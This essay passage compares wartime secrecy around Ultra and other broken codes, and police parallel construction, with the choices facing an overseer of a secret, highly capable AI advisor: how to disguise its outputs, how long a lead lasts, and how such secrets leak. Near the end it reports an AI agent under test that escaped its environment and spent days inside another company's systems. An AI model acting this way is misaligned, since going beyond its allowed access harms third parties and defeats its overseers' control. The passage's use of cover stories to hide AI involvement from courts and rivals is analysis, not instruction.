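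A better-documented case shows how a real agent could provide a cover story. MI5, the British security service, controlled a German spy it called Tate. According to an NSA account, Tate had told his German handler about a new minefield that did not exist. When a submarine sank and the Germans did not know why, Tate angrily radioed that a drunken naval officer was boasting that the minefield had destroyed it. He threatened to give up spying because nobody had listened to his warning. A few days later, an Ultra decrypt showed that the German navy had declared an area off limits to its submarines.

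MI5 did this to keep submarines away, not to protect Ultra. Still, it gave the Germans a false explanation for a real loss through someone they already trusted, and the British could see from the decrypt that the Germans had accepted it. An AI's overseer will usually have to guess whether a cover story has worked.

### Yamamoto, April 1943

On 14 April 1943 American codebreakers read the timetable for Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's tour of Japanese bases in the Solomon Islands. Yamamoto commanded Japan's main fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. He was due to fly from Rabaul to the island of Balalae on 18 April, which would bring him within range of American fighters on Guadalcanal.

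Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, discussed the proposed attack on Yamamoto with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. In his memoirs, Layton recalled that Nimitz first asked whether Japan had a better admiral to replace Yamamoto. Layton thought it had nobody as good. They then considered the risk that Japan would realise its code had been broken. Reading the code had helped the Americans win the battle of Midway the year before and was still producing intelligence. Layton suggested attributing the information to the coastwatchers, mostly Australians who hid on Japanese-held islands and reported by radio on ships and aircraft. Nimitz authorised the attack. Some accounts say that President Roosevelt or the secretary of the navy, Frank Knox, also approved it, but no written order from either has been found.

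Sixteen fighters flew a long, low route over the sea to avoid detection and met Yamamoto's aircraft almost exactly on schedule. They shot it down and killed him. Churchill had warned Auchinleck about this sort of close coincidence, since fighters were unlikely to fly hundreds of miles and find an admiral's aircraft by chance.

The official story was that coastwatchers had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft at Rabaul. This was plausible because coastwatchers often reported Japanese flights. But the Americans told the story mainly to their own forces, and unlike the Mediterranean flights, it gave the Japanese nothing to see before the attack. If Japanese investigators had asked how a man hidden on an island recognised one admiral and knew his route, they would have found no good answer.

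The Americans nearly gave the secret away themselves. On the way back, one of the pilots announced over an open radio channel that he had got Yamamoto. A pilot who had come across the bombers by chance would not have known who was inside. Talk spread around Guadalcanal. Weeks later an Associated Press reporter who had interviewed two of the pilots wrote that American intelligence had been following Yamamoto's movements for days. Military censors stopped the story, and Admiral William Halsey, the commander in the South Pacific, was furious with the pilots. The United States did not announce Yamamoto's death until Japan did in May.

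The gamble succeeded in that the Japanese kept using the same basic code system, but that doesn't show it was a good gamble. The cover story was weak, dozens of people knew it was false, and a single careless censor could have exposed it. The case for the attack rests mostly on Yamamoto's importance, since Nimitz believed Japan could not replace him.

### Parallel construction

Police have a peacetime version of this method, called parallel construction. Investigators learn something from a source they want to hide, then find separate evidence for it and show the court only that evidence.

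In August 2013 Reuters reported on the Special Operations Division of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which passed tips to police around the country. Two dozen agencies worked with it, including the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The tips came from foreign intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of telephone records. According to documents Reuters obtained, agents had to leave the division out of their reports, testimony and even conversations with prosecutors.

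A former federal agent said the division would tell agents to be at a certain truck stop at a certain time and look for a certain vehicle. The agents would ask the state police to find a reason to stop it and have a dog search it for drugs. The report would say that the case began with a traffic stop. As in the Mediterranean, the visible discovery really happened, and the officers hid only how they had known where to look.

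Prosecutors could be deceived too. One told Reuters that a DEA agent had said the tip in a Florida case came from an informant. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that it came from an NSA intercept. DEA officials defended parallel construction as legal, decades old and used almost daily. Outsiders can't tell how often it happens, because when it succeeds the court file looks like any other.

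Phone trackers led to similar secrecy. A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after one model, imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their location. The FBI made local police sign non-disclosure agreements before they could buy one. In a 2009 email that the American Civil Liberties Union later published, a Florida police sergeant explained that officers' reports attributed the suspect's location to a confidential source. In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used the technology about 4,300 times since 2007.

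A cover story is harder to maintain in court than against an enemy navy, because defence lawyers can question the people who tell it. The agreement signed by the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, therefore required the office to drop a prosecution, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal how the device worked. In a robbery case in Tallahassee, Florida, that The Washington Post described, the defendant faced at least four years in prison, but prosecutors offered six months' probation after the judge ordered the police to show the tracker to the defence. They gave up most of what they could have gained in order to protect the source, as a commander does by letting a convoy pass.

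Police have since begun to hide their use of an AI system, facial recognition software, in the same way. The software compares a picture of someone, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and suggests who the person might be. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on records from police departments in 15 states that had used it in more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Officers often failed to tell the people they arrested that they had used the software. In some reports they wrote only that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", and in others they credited a witness or an officer with the identification. The police in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention the software in their reports.

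In January 2025 the Post found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people based on the software's matches, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. In May it reported that New Orleans police had received automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that searched for wanted people. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, although a city law restricted facial recognition and required the police to report its use to the city council. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

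Unlike a wartime decrypt, which gave the British the Germans' own words, a facial match is a guess. If a report says only that a witness recognised the suspect, the defence doesn't know there was a computer match to challenge, and a witness who was shown the computer's choice may just agree with it. If the match was wrong, the witness's identification then repeats the mistake while looking like independent evidence. Similarly, an AI advisor's overseer might hide the source of a wrong answer from the people who could have corrected it.

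### Which AI outputs an overseer can cover

An overseer can give an output a cover story if someone could plausibly have reached it by ordinary means. This is easiest with a common kind of software flaw. Suppose an unreleased model finds a mistake in how a hospital system handles unusually long patient names. The overseer could ask a human security team to test that part of the program, without saying why. The team would try some long names, see the system crash and report the crash to the software's maker. Everything in the report would be true, and anyone could repeat the test.

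Like the Mediterranean crews, the testers would be making a real discovery after someone had told them where to look. As with the crews, a team that always searched in the right place would attract attention, so the overseer might have to pay for some fruitless searches as well. The cover story is harder to believe if experts have missed the flaw for twenty years, or if it works only in combination with four others, because finding such a flaw unaided would take much more talent.

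A proof is far harder to disguise, because the method is part of the proof. If an advisor proves a famous conjecture with ideas that no mathematician has used before, readers will see those ideas even if the author's name is hidden. The overseer could pay a mathematician to take the credit, but colleagues would ask where the ideas came from and expect to find earlier papers, lectures and failed attempts. The supposed author would also have to answer questions about the proof and, before long, produce something else as good. The overseer might publish a small part of the work without raising suspicion, but that would give up most of the benefit.

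Forecasts fall in between. If an advisor predicts that an army will move through a certain valley, the overseer can buy satellite pictures of the valley and show people those instead. If it predicts that a minister will resign in March for reasons the minister has told nobody, the overseer may have no other evidence to show. The overseer couldn't pass off a long run of such correct predictions as luck, unless some known method of forecasting does nearly as well.

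A withheld output may also become easier to cover over time, because as public AI models improve, an overseer can credit one of them with a result that would have looked impossible a year earlier. A decrypt, by contrast, was usually worthless within a week. But the prospect of a better cover story is a poor reason to delay fixing a software flaw. If a public model could plausibly have found the flaw, an attacker could use the same model to find it, so the flaws that are easiest to cover are often the most urgent to fix.

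## How secrets leaked, and the rules meant to stop it

A cover story may satisfy an enemy who has noticed something odd, but it is useless if an insider reveals the secret. Codebreakers had to worry about leaks from their own ministers, newspapers and staff, as well as about commanders whose repeated success might make the enemy suspicious.

### Ministers: the Soviet telegrams of 1927

In May 1927 London police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company, to look for a missing British military document, but did not find it. The British government wanted to break off relations with the Soviet Union and needed to show the public some proof of Soviet misconduct. On 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read to the House of Commons from secret telegrams between Moscow and its diplomats. Two days later the foreign secretary and the home secretary quoted more of them, and the government published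 a selection.

Moscow could easily guess how Britain had got them. It changed its diplomatic ciphers to the one-time pad. The sender combines a message with a list of random numbers shared only with the receiver, and both destroy the list after using it once. If nobody copies or reuses the list, a codebreaker cannot work out the message. The British did not read important Soviet diplomatic messages again before the Second World War.

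Ministers had some reason to think that disclosure would do only temporary harm. British governments had released Soviet messages in 1920 and quoted others in 1923. Each time the Russians changed their ciphers, and the codebreakers broke the new ones. But the Russians had only replaced one weak system with another, so these successes could not show what would happen when they chose a strong one.

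The government also gained little by quoting the telegrams, because it had a large majority and could have broken off relations without them. No one had obtained a second copy from another source, as Reginald Hall had done with the Zimmermann telegram ten years earlier.

The obvious rule was never to quote a decrypt in public, and the surest way to enforce it was to show decrypts to fewer people. Churchill, who in 1920 had argued for publishing decrypts, later agreed. In the autumn of 1940 he complained that too many officials were receiving Enigma decrypts and had the list cut.

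### The press: Midway, June 1942

On 7 June 1942, three days after American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers near Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported on its front page that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. The article named Japanese ships and grouped them by force. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been aboard the carrier *Lexington* when it was lost in May. On the ship that brought the survivors home, he had apparently seen a message from Admiral Nimitz that drew on decrypted Japanese messages.

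The article credited naval intelligence and did not mention codebreaking. But a Japanese officer who read it would have recognised the organisation of his own fleet, and might have wondered who could have supplied such a complete list. The voluntary censorship code that American newspapers followed mainly covered the movements of Allied ships, so the *Tribune* could argue that it had broken no rule. The censors then extended the code to cover such reports.

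The government also tried to punish the newspaper, and in August a grand jury met in Chicago to decide whether to charge anyone. To show that the article had harmed the country, navy officers would have had to tell the jurors that America was reading Japan's naval code. The officers refused, and the jury brought no charges. Police departments later had the same problem with their phone trackers.

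The attempt made the leak worse. Announcing a grand jury drew attention to an article most people had forgotten, and at the end of August a congressman said openly in the House of Representatives that the navy had broken the Japanese code.

Japan replaced its main naval codebook in mid-August, and American codebreakers feared that the *Tribune* article was the cause. But Japan replaced the book from time to time, and had done so shortly before Midway. No known Japanese record shows that anyone there noticed the article. Japan also kept the same basic type of code, which suggests a routine change, because a navy that blamed its code for the loss of four carriers would probably have wanted a different type.

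Germany learned a little from the American press. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the NSA, captured German cryptanalysts denied having known of any Allied codebreaking effort against them. But they had inferred some things from wartime newspaper articles and from a book by Herbert Yardley, a former head of American codebreaking who published his memoirs in 1931.

### An insider: John Cairncross

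John Cairncross, a British civil servant whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the 1930s, worked at Bletchley from 1942 to 1943. He smuggled decrypts out in his clothes and gave them to his Soviet contact in London. Some of the decrypts described the German air force units gathering for the battle of Kursk in July 1943. It is hard to say how much difference these made, because the Soviets had other sources and the British were also officially passing on disguised warnings.

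Bletchley tried to prevent this by dividing up the work. Staff in one hut were not supposed to know what the next hut did, so a traitor could take only part of the secret. Managers also explained why silence mattered. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of a book on why Germany trusted Enigma, describes how knowing the truth made people realise how much damage a lapse could do. Neither measure helped much against Cairncross, who worked in the hut that translated and sent out finished decrypts. He passed the secret on because it was important.

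Britain had decided not to tell Moscow about Ultra because Germany was reading so many Soviet messages. Deutsch writes that the British often learned more about the Soviet army from German reports of those messages than from their Soviet allies. If Soviet commanders had discussed Ultra by radio, the Germans would probably have found out. Cairncross's leak exposed Britain to that danger and gave it no chance to set conditions.

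The Germans don't seem to have learned anything by this route. Soviet intelligence had its own reason to be discreet, since it wanted to protect its agent. It also had the one-time pads that Moscow had adopted after Baldwin's speech, so British carelessness in 1927 may have helped protect the Enigma secret in 1943.

The British did not begin to uncover Cairncross's spying until 1951, and he confessed only in 1964. Someone who learns a secret and benefits from hiding that they know it will not react in a way the owner can see. So an overseer who sees no reaction from a rival can't be sure that the rival doesn't know.

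### Patterns of success: what the Germans suspected

The Germans had more evidence that Enigma had been broken than a long run of lost ships. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found decrypts of their own messages among Polish papers, which also showed that two mathematics students were earning exceptionally large salaries. According to Meyer, German investigators then questioned captured Polish codebreakers, who admitted that they had read Enigma but did not explain how. Later in the war, two Polish officers in a prison camp made the same admission. They had run sections of the codebreaking bureau but had never known the details of the method, because the Poles had strictly compartmentalized the work.

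The German cryptographers found a weakness in the way Enigma operators told each other the starting position for a message. They thought that exploiting it would take either a special machine or a very long job with punched cards, and doubted that the Poles had managed anything so big. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* explains that the Poles had in fact built such a machine, the forerunner of Bletchley's bombe. The Germans fixed the weakness in 1940, increased the number of cables that swapped pairs of letters from six to ten, and decided that Enigma was safe again.

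The Germans kept finding other explanations for their losses. According to Times Higher Education, they blamed the sinking of the *Bismarck* on loose talk and secret agents. In September 1941 a British submarine surprised German submarines meeting in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, doubted that this was a coincidence. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) records that the navy reviewed the security of its ciphers the following month and found no problems.

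In August 1943 an agent in Washington warned the Germans that the Americans were reading the orders sent to German submarines. German military intelligence considered this agent its best in the city. Losses at sea supported the report, because between 3 and 11 August Allied forces had turned up at every planned German submarine meeting point. The navy's war diary called the claim very improbable but ordered a careful check. The security staff ruled out continuous reading of the cipher, but thought the Allies might have taken settings from a sunken submarine. They therefore ordered crews to alter the printed settings with a keyword. This would defeat someone with a stolen list, but Bletchley and its American partners were mostly working out the settings themselves.

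A similar scare followed in March 1944. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a US Navy history based largely on decrypted submarine messages, describes how the Allies sank two German supply ships in the Indian Ocean within about a month. A submarine captain who saw the second sink reported that someone must have "systematically compromised" the refuelling. Within two days, headquarters was sending emergency cipher settings based on the names of crew members, which only the captains concerned could work out. These settings, too, guarded against theft and treason.

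The American codebreakers tried to see the problem as the Germans would. They counted 48 major meetings of German submarines at sea between September 1943 and March 1944, and found that the submarines had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. They thought this pattern was irregular enough to be put down to ordinary patrols, which the Germans expected to find almost anywhere. The crisis came from two important losses close together in an almost empty ocean. In Wang's model of suspicion, the observer only counts successes, but here the location of the losses mattered more than their number.

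Two weeks later an American slip nearly gave the Germans better evidence. The Germans decrypted an Allied message containing a position for the submarine U-843 that the Americans had learned from Ultra. Headquarters asked the captain whether anyone had seen him. He had not noticed any Allied forces, and the position was very accurate. But he had sent a radio message on 24 March, and the Allies could have calculated his later position by direction finding, in which several stations take a signal's bearing and find where the lines cross. The German inquiry into the supply ships similarly concluded that direction finding and analysis of radio traffic could have led the Allies to them.

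The German investigators kept choosing explanations that were partly true. The Allies were good at radar and direction finding, and they did capture cipher material. Investigators who ask whether something else could explain a loss will usually find that it could. To detect codebreaking, they would have needed to look for losses that *only* codebreaking could explain, or send a false message in Enigma and see whether the Allies reacted.

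The organisation of German intelligence made this harder. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the armed forces' high command, never saw the decrypts found in 1939, because an army official he was on bad terms with kept them. According to Meyer, the navy apparently never heard about the Polish success, and the high command never heard about the agent in Washington. A secrecy order Hitler issued in 1940 limited people to the information they needed for their own work. The Allies used the same principle to protect Ultra, but in Germany it stopped investigators from combining their evidence.

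Fenner had also helped to develop Enigma, so he was judging his own work. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, had less excuse. In 1970 he was still insisting that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. According to Ratcliff, he argued that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph, and that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it decrypted, though the U-843 message was such a sign.

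Meyer doubts that the Germans were as confident as they said after the war. From 1943 they moved secret orders from radio to cables and couriers where they could, and spread their traffic over many more keys. In 1944 a naval lieutenant named Frowein showed that someone could find an Enigma key from 50 letters of known text. The navy decorated him and ordered new wheels, but too late to matter. These precautions suggest real worry, but Meyer also suspects that the Germans had some idea of the Allies' deciphering machines. That is harder to accept. A wheel with adjustable notches, which would have made Enigma harder to break, was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure.

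British officials were little better at judging their own ciphers. German codebreakers read British naval messages for years while the Admiralty, according to Deutsch, ignored mounting signs of it. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G, describes the German rules for protecting this source. Staff could radio urgent findings only in exceptional cases, and they had to reword the original and omit where the findings came from. In 1943 the German submarine command broke these rules by sending its captains a message that revealed the source. Bletchley read it, and the British replaced their ciphers.

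Meyer uses the German inquiries to question the basic Allied assumption that a codebreaking success ends as soon as the enemy knows about it. The Germans knew in 1939 that someone had read Enigma, and they kept using it for five and a half years. Replacing a machine that every unit depends on is expensive, and people facing that expense may settle for a partial repair. But Meyer also writes that the Allied success was precarious. A few more questions to the right prisoner might have ended it, so the case is better evidence that the effects of exposure are uncertain than that exposure is harmless.

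### The fourth wheel, February 1942

The fourth wheel kept Bletchley from reading the submarines' messages from February to December 1942. The codebreakers had 26 times as many wheel positions to search, and their bombes were built for three wheels. The Germans had also introduced a new codebook for weather reports, so the codebreakers lost the predictable phrases they fed to the machines. Naval Historical Review counts 129 ships sunk in June, 136 in July and 117 in August, though it adds that German codebreakers were doing especially well against British naval ciphers at the time.

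General caution probably encouraged the German navy to add the fourth wheel, but there is little reason to think that the Germans had detected the codebreaking. Meyer lists the wheel among the changes that the navy made while it was worrying about captured settings. Dönitz had doubts in September 1941, but submarines were already carrying the wheel by December, when an operator used it by mistake and allowed Bletchley to work out its wiring. Manufacturers can't design, build and distribute a new machine to a fleet in that time. The navy's review had also just declared the existing cipher sound. Ratcliff describes the wheel as one of several improvements that made the naval machine much safer than those of the army and air force.

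Early accounts got the order of events wrong. In 1977, Deutsch attributed the blackout to a new codebook and a separate key for submarines, and dated the fourth wheel to March 1943. Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4* and Ratcliff both date the wheel to February 1942.

Another German precaution helped the British to recover. Erskine explains in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* that the navy used codebooks to shorten its signals as a defence against direction finding. In October 1942 British sailors took the new weather codebook from a sinking submarine, and two of them drowned. With it, Bletchley could predict the text of the submarines' weather reports. It also found that operators sent these reports with the fourth wheel in a position where it had no effect. The old bombes could therefore find the settings of the other three, which left only 26 positions to try for the fourth.

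No rule about using Ultra could have prevented the blackout. A commander who passed up an attack in January 1942 to protect the submarine decrypts would have gained very little.

### Who could read Ultra, and what they could do with it

The British delivered Ultra to commanders abroad through Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to major headquarters. Each unit received messages from Britain by radio in a strong cipher. Its officer took each message to the commander, stayed while the commander read it, answered questions, then took it back and destroyed it. The officers held low ranks to avoid attention. About 40 units were working by the end of the war.

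Often only the commander and one or two others at a headquarters were allowed to know that intelligence came from Ultra. They were forbidden to repeat a message, refer to it in their own signals, or go anywhere the enemy might capture them. The travel restriction annoyed the more adventurous generals. An order that relied on Ultra had to make sense without it, so that a captured copy would not reveal the source.

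Before acting, a commander also needed a second source that could explain the action. In the Mediterranean this was usually a reconnaissance flight, but Ratcliff mentions that a prisoner's statement or a direction-finding report would also do. In March 1944 General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, set a stricter standard than Churchill, who had allowed for "great occasions". Marshall told American commanders that a momentary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the secret source.

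### Did the rule lose Crete?

Some people have blamed the second-source rule for the loss of Crete. When German paratroops landed on 20 May 1941, the island's commander, Major-General Bernard Freyberg, already knew the outline of their plan from Ultra. The Germans captured the airfield at Maleme after one day, partly because few troops defended its western side, and then flew in reinforcements. In a 1991 biography, Freyberg's son Paul argued that his father had wanted to strengthen Maleme but had orders not to act on Ultra without another source. Freyberg supposedly kept this to himself for the rest of his life.

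No written order forbidding the general to put more soldiers around the airfield has come to light, though he had only just learned about Ultra and might have taken its secrecy rules very literally. Having promised to keep the secret, he also could not have defended himself in public. But applying the rules here would have made little sense, because they were mainly meant to stop the enemy from wondering how an attacker had found a target. Reinforcing an airfield would not have seemed strange for a general who expected an invasion, especially when German paratroops had landed in Greece a few weeks earlier and German aircraft were bombing the island.

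The historian Antony Beevor argued instead, in the same year, that Freyberg had misread the intelligence and worried too much about an invasion by sea. Freyberg's conduct fits this explanation better. Early in May he told Churchill that an attack from the air alone did not worry him, but that a simultaneous landing from the sea would be another matter. On the second night of the battle, after the paratroop landings had removed any need to hide knowledge of the attack, one of the battalions due to counter-attack at Maleme waited for other troops to take over its position near the coast. The counter-attack began so late that daylight exposed it to German aircraft. Secrecy may have kept Freyberg from acting on the intelligence, but the evidence for this is weak.

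Deutsch reports a similar claim by Winterbotham, that Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, lost his post because he could not tell his critics that Ultra had guided his decisions. Winterbotham's account of Coventry shows that he is not a reliable witness. Such stories are attractive because a secret source can excuse almost any decision, and for thirty years no outsider could check them.

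### Marshall's letters to Dewey, 1944

Rules could bind generals, but not a politician running against the president. In September 1944 Marshall learned that Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, knew that America had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Dewey could have used this in the campaign to accuse President Roosevelt of ignoring a warning.

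Marshall sent an officer in civilian clothes to Tulsa with a letter for Dewey. In the opening, Marshall asked him to read no further unless he agreed to keep the contents to himself. Dewey read far enough to see that the subject was codes, and gave the letter back. He already knew something about the matter and was unwilling to promise silence about facts he might have learned elsewhere. He also suspected that Roosevelt was behind the approach.

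The officer brought a second letter to Albany two days later. This time Dewey could keep it and discuss it with an adviser. Marshall wrote that the president did not know about the letter, that Japan was still using the diplomatic cipher, and that the Japanese ambassador's reports from Berlin were America's main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. Dewey found it hard to believe that the Japanese had not changed the cipher, but he did not mention it in the campaign, and he lost the election.

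Marshall protected a secret by telling Dewey more of it, including that the Allies were reading German codes. This worked because Dewey could see why the secret mattered. But Dewey had to rely on the word of a general who served his opponent, and voters who might have cared about what Roosevelt knew in 1941 did not hear the argument until after the war.

### What the rules cost

Marshall knew how much damage delay could do. On the morning of 7 December 1941 he read a decrypt showing that Japan's ambassador was to deliver a final message at 1 p.m. in Washington, shortly after dawn in Hawaii. He decided to warn American commanders in the Pacific, but he did not telephone because he did not trust the scrambler to keep the call private. He later said that the danger of revealing the codebreaking was one of his reasons. The army's radio link to Hawaii was not working, so the warning went by commercial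 telegraph and reached the general in Honolulu after the attack. Nobody can be sure that a telephone call would have arrived in time to help.

Strict limits on who could see such decrypts had already kept most of them from the commanders in Hawaii. Even in Washington, the few officials allowed to see them usually read each one while a messenger waited and then handed it back, so they had trouble comparing one with another.

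Disguising the source as a secret agent, "Boniface", led some officials in the British army and air ministries to discount the reports, because they had a low opinion of agents. Senior commanders could learn the real source, but their subordinates received orders that did not fit anything they could see. Planners might send a pilot to search an empty patch of sea, or order a captain to change course, without telling them why.

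After the war, secrecy kept people from drawing lessons from what had happened. The liaison officers had destroyed their copies, so the armies' files contain no Ultra records, as Deutsch notes. Campbell writes that most of Britain's official historians of the campaigns did not know about Ultra. Some repeated cover stories as fact, and a staff college that taught from their books would have credited a victory to a lucky patrol rather than to the codebreakers.

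People who did not know a secret could also destroy it by accident. In his second letter, Marshall told Dewey that agents of the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime spy agency, had searched the Japanese embassy's offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan responded by changing the code its military attachés used worldwide. More than a year later, the Americans still could not read the new code.

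## How an AI advisor differs from a broken cipher

When Japan changed its attachés' code, the Americans lost a source overnight. A rival can't make an AI advisor useless by changing a code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* quotes Krier (2025), who compared the head start that a few users of powerful AI might gain to "the decisive strategic edge gained by codebreakers during wartime". The AI users' edge may well be as large as the codebreakers', but it probably won't last as long, and an AI's advice needs more checking than a decrypted message.

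### How long a lead lasts

An AI developer's advantage lasts until a rival builds an equally good system. The developer can't do much to delay that, because its rivals are trying to build better systems anyway.

Public models give some idea of how long this takes. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. That median understates how long companies stayed ahead, because some models lost first place to another from the same company, as OpenAI's o1-mini did to o1.

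A more useful question is how long rivals take to match a given level. Many of the closest followers are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026. At hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 equal to a model from February 2026 at hacking and to one from December 2025 overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap for the next version, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

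For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, or six on a stricter comparison. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The true gaps may be larger, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

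News reports can make a lead in AI seem to vanish faster than it does. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. According to Aspen Digital, a policy programme, British and American government testers then found K3 well below the newest leading models at hacking, so Amodei's estimate may still have been right.

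All these figures compare public models, and an unreleased one starts further ahead. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, so another public model overtook it only almost 18 months after OpenAI first had it. OpenAI's lead over its rivals' private models may have been shorter. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The owner of a secret advisor may already have lost its lead to a rival's unreleased model without knowing it.

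Rivals must also be able to afford the capability, which is becoming easier. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 25-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only threefold on another.

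### Acting now or waiting for something bigger

Suppose an AI lead has a one in six chance of ending each month, so that it lasts six months on average. Its yearly persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model, meaning the chance that it survives a whole year, is then (5/6)¹², or about 0.11.

Suppose their ordinary die sets stakes from 1 to 6 once a year, with a discount rate of 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. The capability is then worth about 3.7 to an owner who acts every time, and acting reduces expected future gains by 0.9 × 0.056 × 3.7, or about 0.19. The stakes are always at least 1, so the owner should act at once whatever the roll. Even if acting were certain to expose the advisor, the loss would be about 0.35.

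Very large stakes could overturn this. With one roll a year, the owner should pass up a 1 only if the top side of the die were worth nearly 100 instead of 6. But an owner may have good reason to expect something that large soon. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a crisis next month will make the advisor worth 100, and that acting today would halve the chance that the advisor is still secret and ahead by then, from 83 to 42 percent. Acting today would reduce expected gains by about 4.2, so the owner should pass up anything worth less than that.

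The result also depends on how often there is an occasion to use the advantage. A commander in the Mediterranean had a convoy to consider every few days, and a general-purpose advisor may produce something useful just as often. The table uses the same one-in-six chance, on the assumption that each use halves the chance of keeping the advantage until the next occasion.

| How often an occasion arises | With stakes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | With stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
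|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Act on anything | Act on anything |
| Once a month | Act on 3 or more | Act on 16 or more |

A short lead rules out saving the advisor for an unspecified emergency years away, but it doesn't by itself justify acting on all of its advice. Waiting that long was reasonable with a broken cipher that the enemy might keep using for a decade.

The one-in-six chance is a simplification. If rivals nearly always need at least four months, a new lead is fairly safe for its first few weeks and very unsafe by the end of the year. A developer that replaces each advisor with a better one may also stay ahead for much longer than any single advisor does, as American companies collectively have since 2023. An overseer who wants to hide the size of its overall lead therefore has more reason to be patient than one who wants to hide a single model. But people already assume that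 the leading companies have something better in-house, so acting on the advice would reveal less about the overall lead.

### How an AI secret gets out

The codebreakers at Bletchley worried most that acting on decrypted messages would reveal that they had broken the cipher. An AI's capabilities can become known in several ways whether or not the overseer acts on its advice. Each of these lowers persistence as well as stealth, which weakens the case for not acting on the advice.

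The most damaging breach is theft of the model's weights, the numbers a developer sets by training that determine how the model behaves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists foreign governments, terrorists and competitors as possible thieves, and adds that intruders might instead secretly run their own jobs on a company's machines. Cairncross gave Moscow some of Bletchley's decrypts, but he couldn't give it the means to produce more. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole advisor, provided they have enough computers to run it, and like Moscow they would have good reason to keep quiet. The overseer might then go on withholding outputs from a rival who can already produce them.

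Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be one way for smaller developers to keep up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, combined. Yet by the following June Zhipu was only months behind. Outsiders can't easily distil a model they can't use, so keeping it in-house mostly prevents this. But if the company trains its public models on data from the secret one, rivals may be able to learn from it indirectly by distilling those. Repairing a flaw gives rivals very little to train on, so the danger of distillation is a reason to withhold the model but not to leave the flaw unrepaired.

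Bletchley's staff could not resign and join the German navy's cipher office, but an AI researcher may well move to a competitor. Even if the researcher takes no documents, their knowledge of which approach worked can save the competitor months of failed experiments.

Outsiders can also see the data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, and puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Such estimates show how much computing a company could be doing, but not whether its machines are serving customers or running a secret project.

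An AI system may even expose itself, whereas a decrypted message stays in the safe where it is locked. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking tasks when an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, got out of its test environment. Aspen Digital recounts that the agent was active on the internet for several days and spent about two and a half of them inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

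Acting on an AI's advice can still reveal information, and AI has made one such action, publishing a repair, riskier. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done this with the Firefox web browser, turning repairs that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The comparison exposes the flaw rather than the advisor. This risk is a poor reason to leave a flaw in place, though it is a good reason to deliver repairs quickly once they are public.

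### Could a company hide rapid progress?

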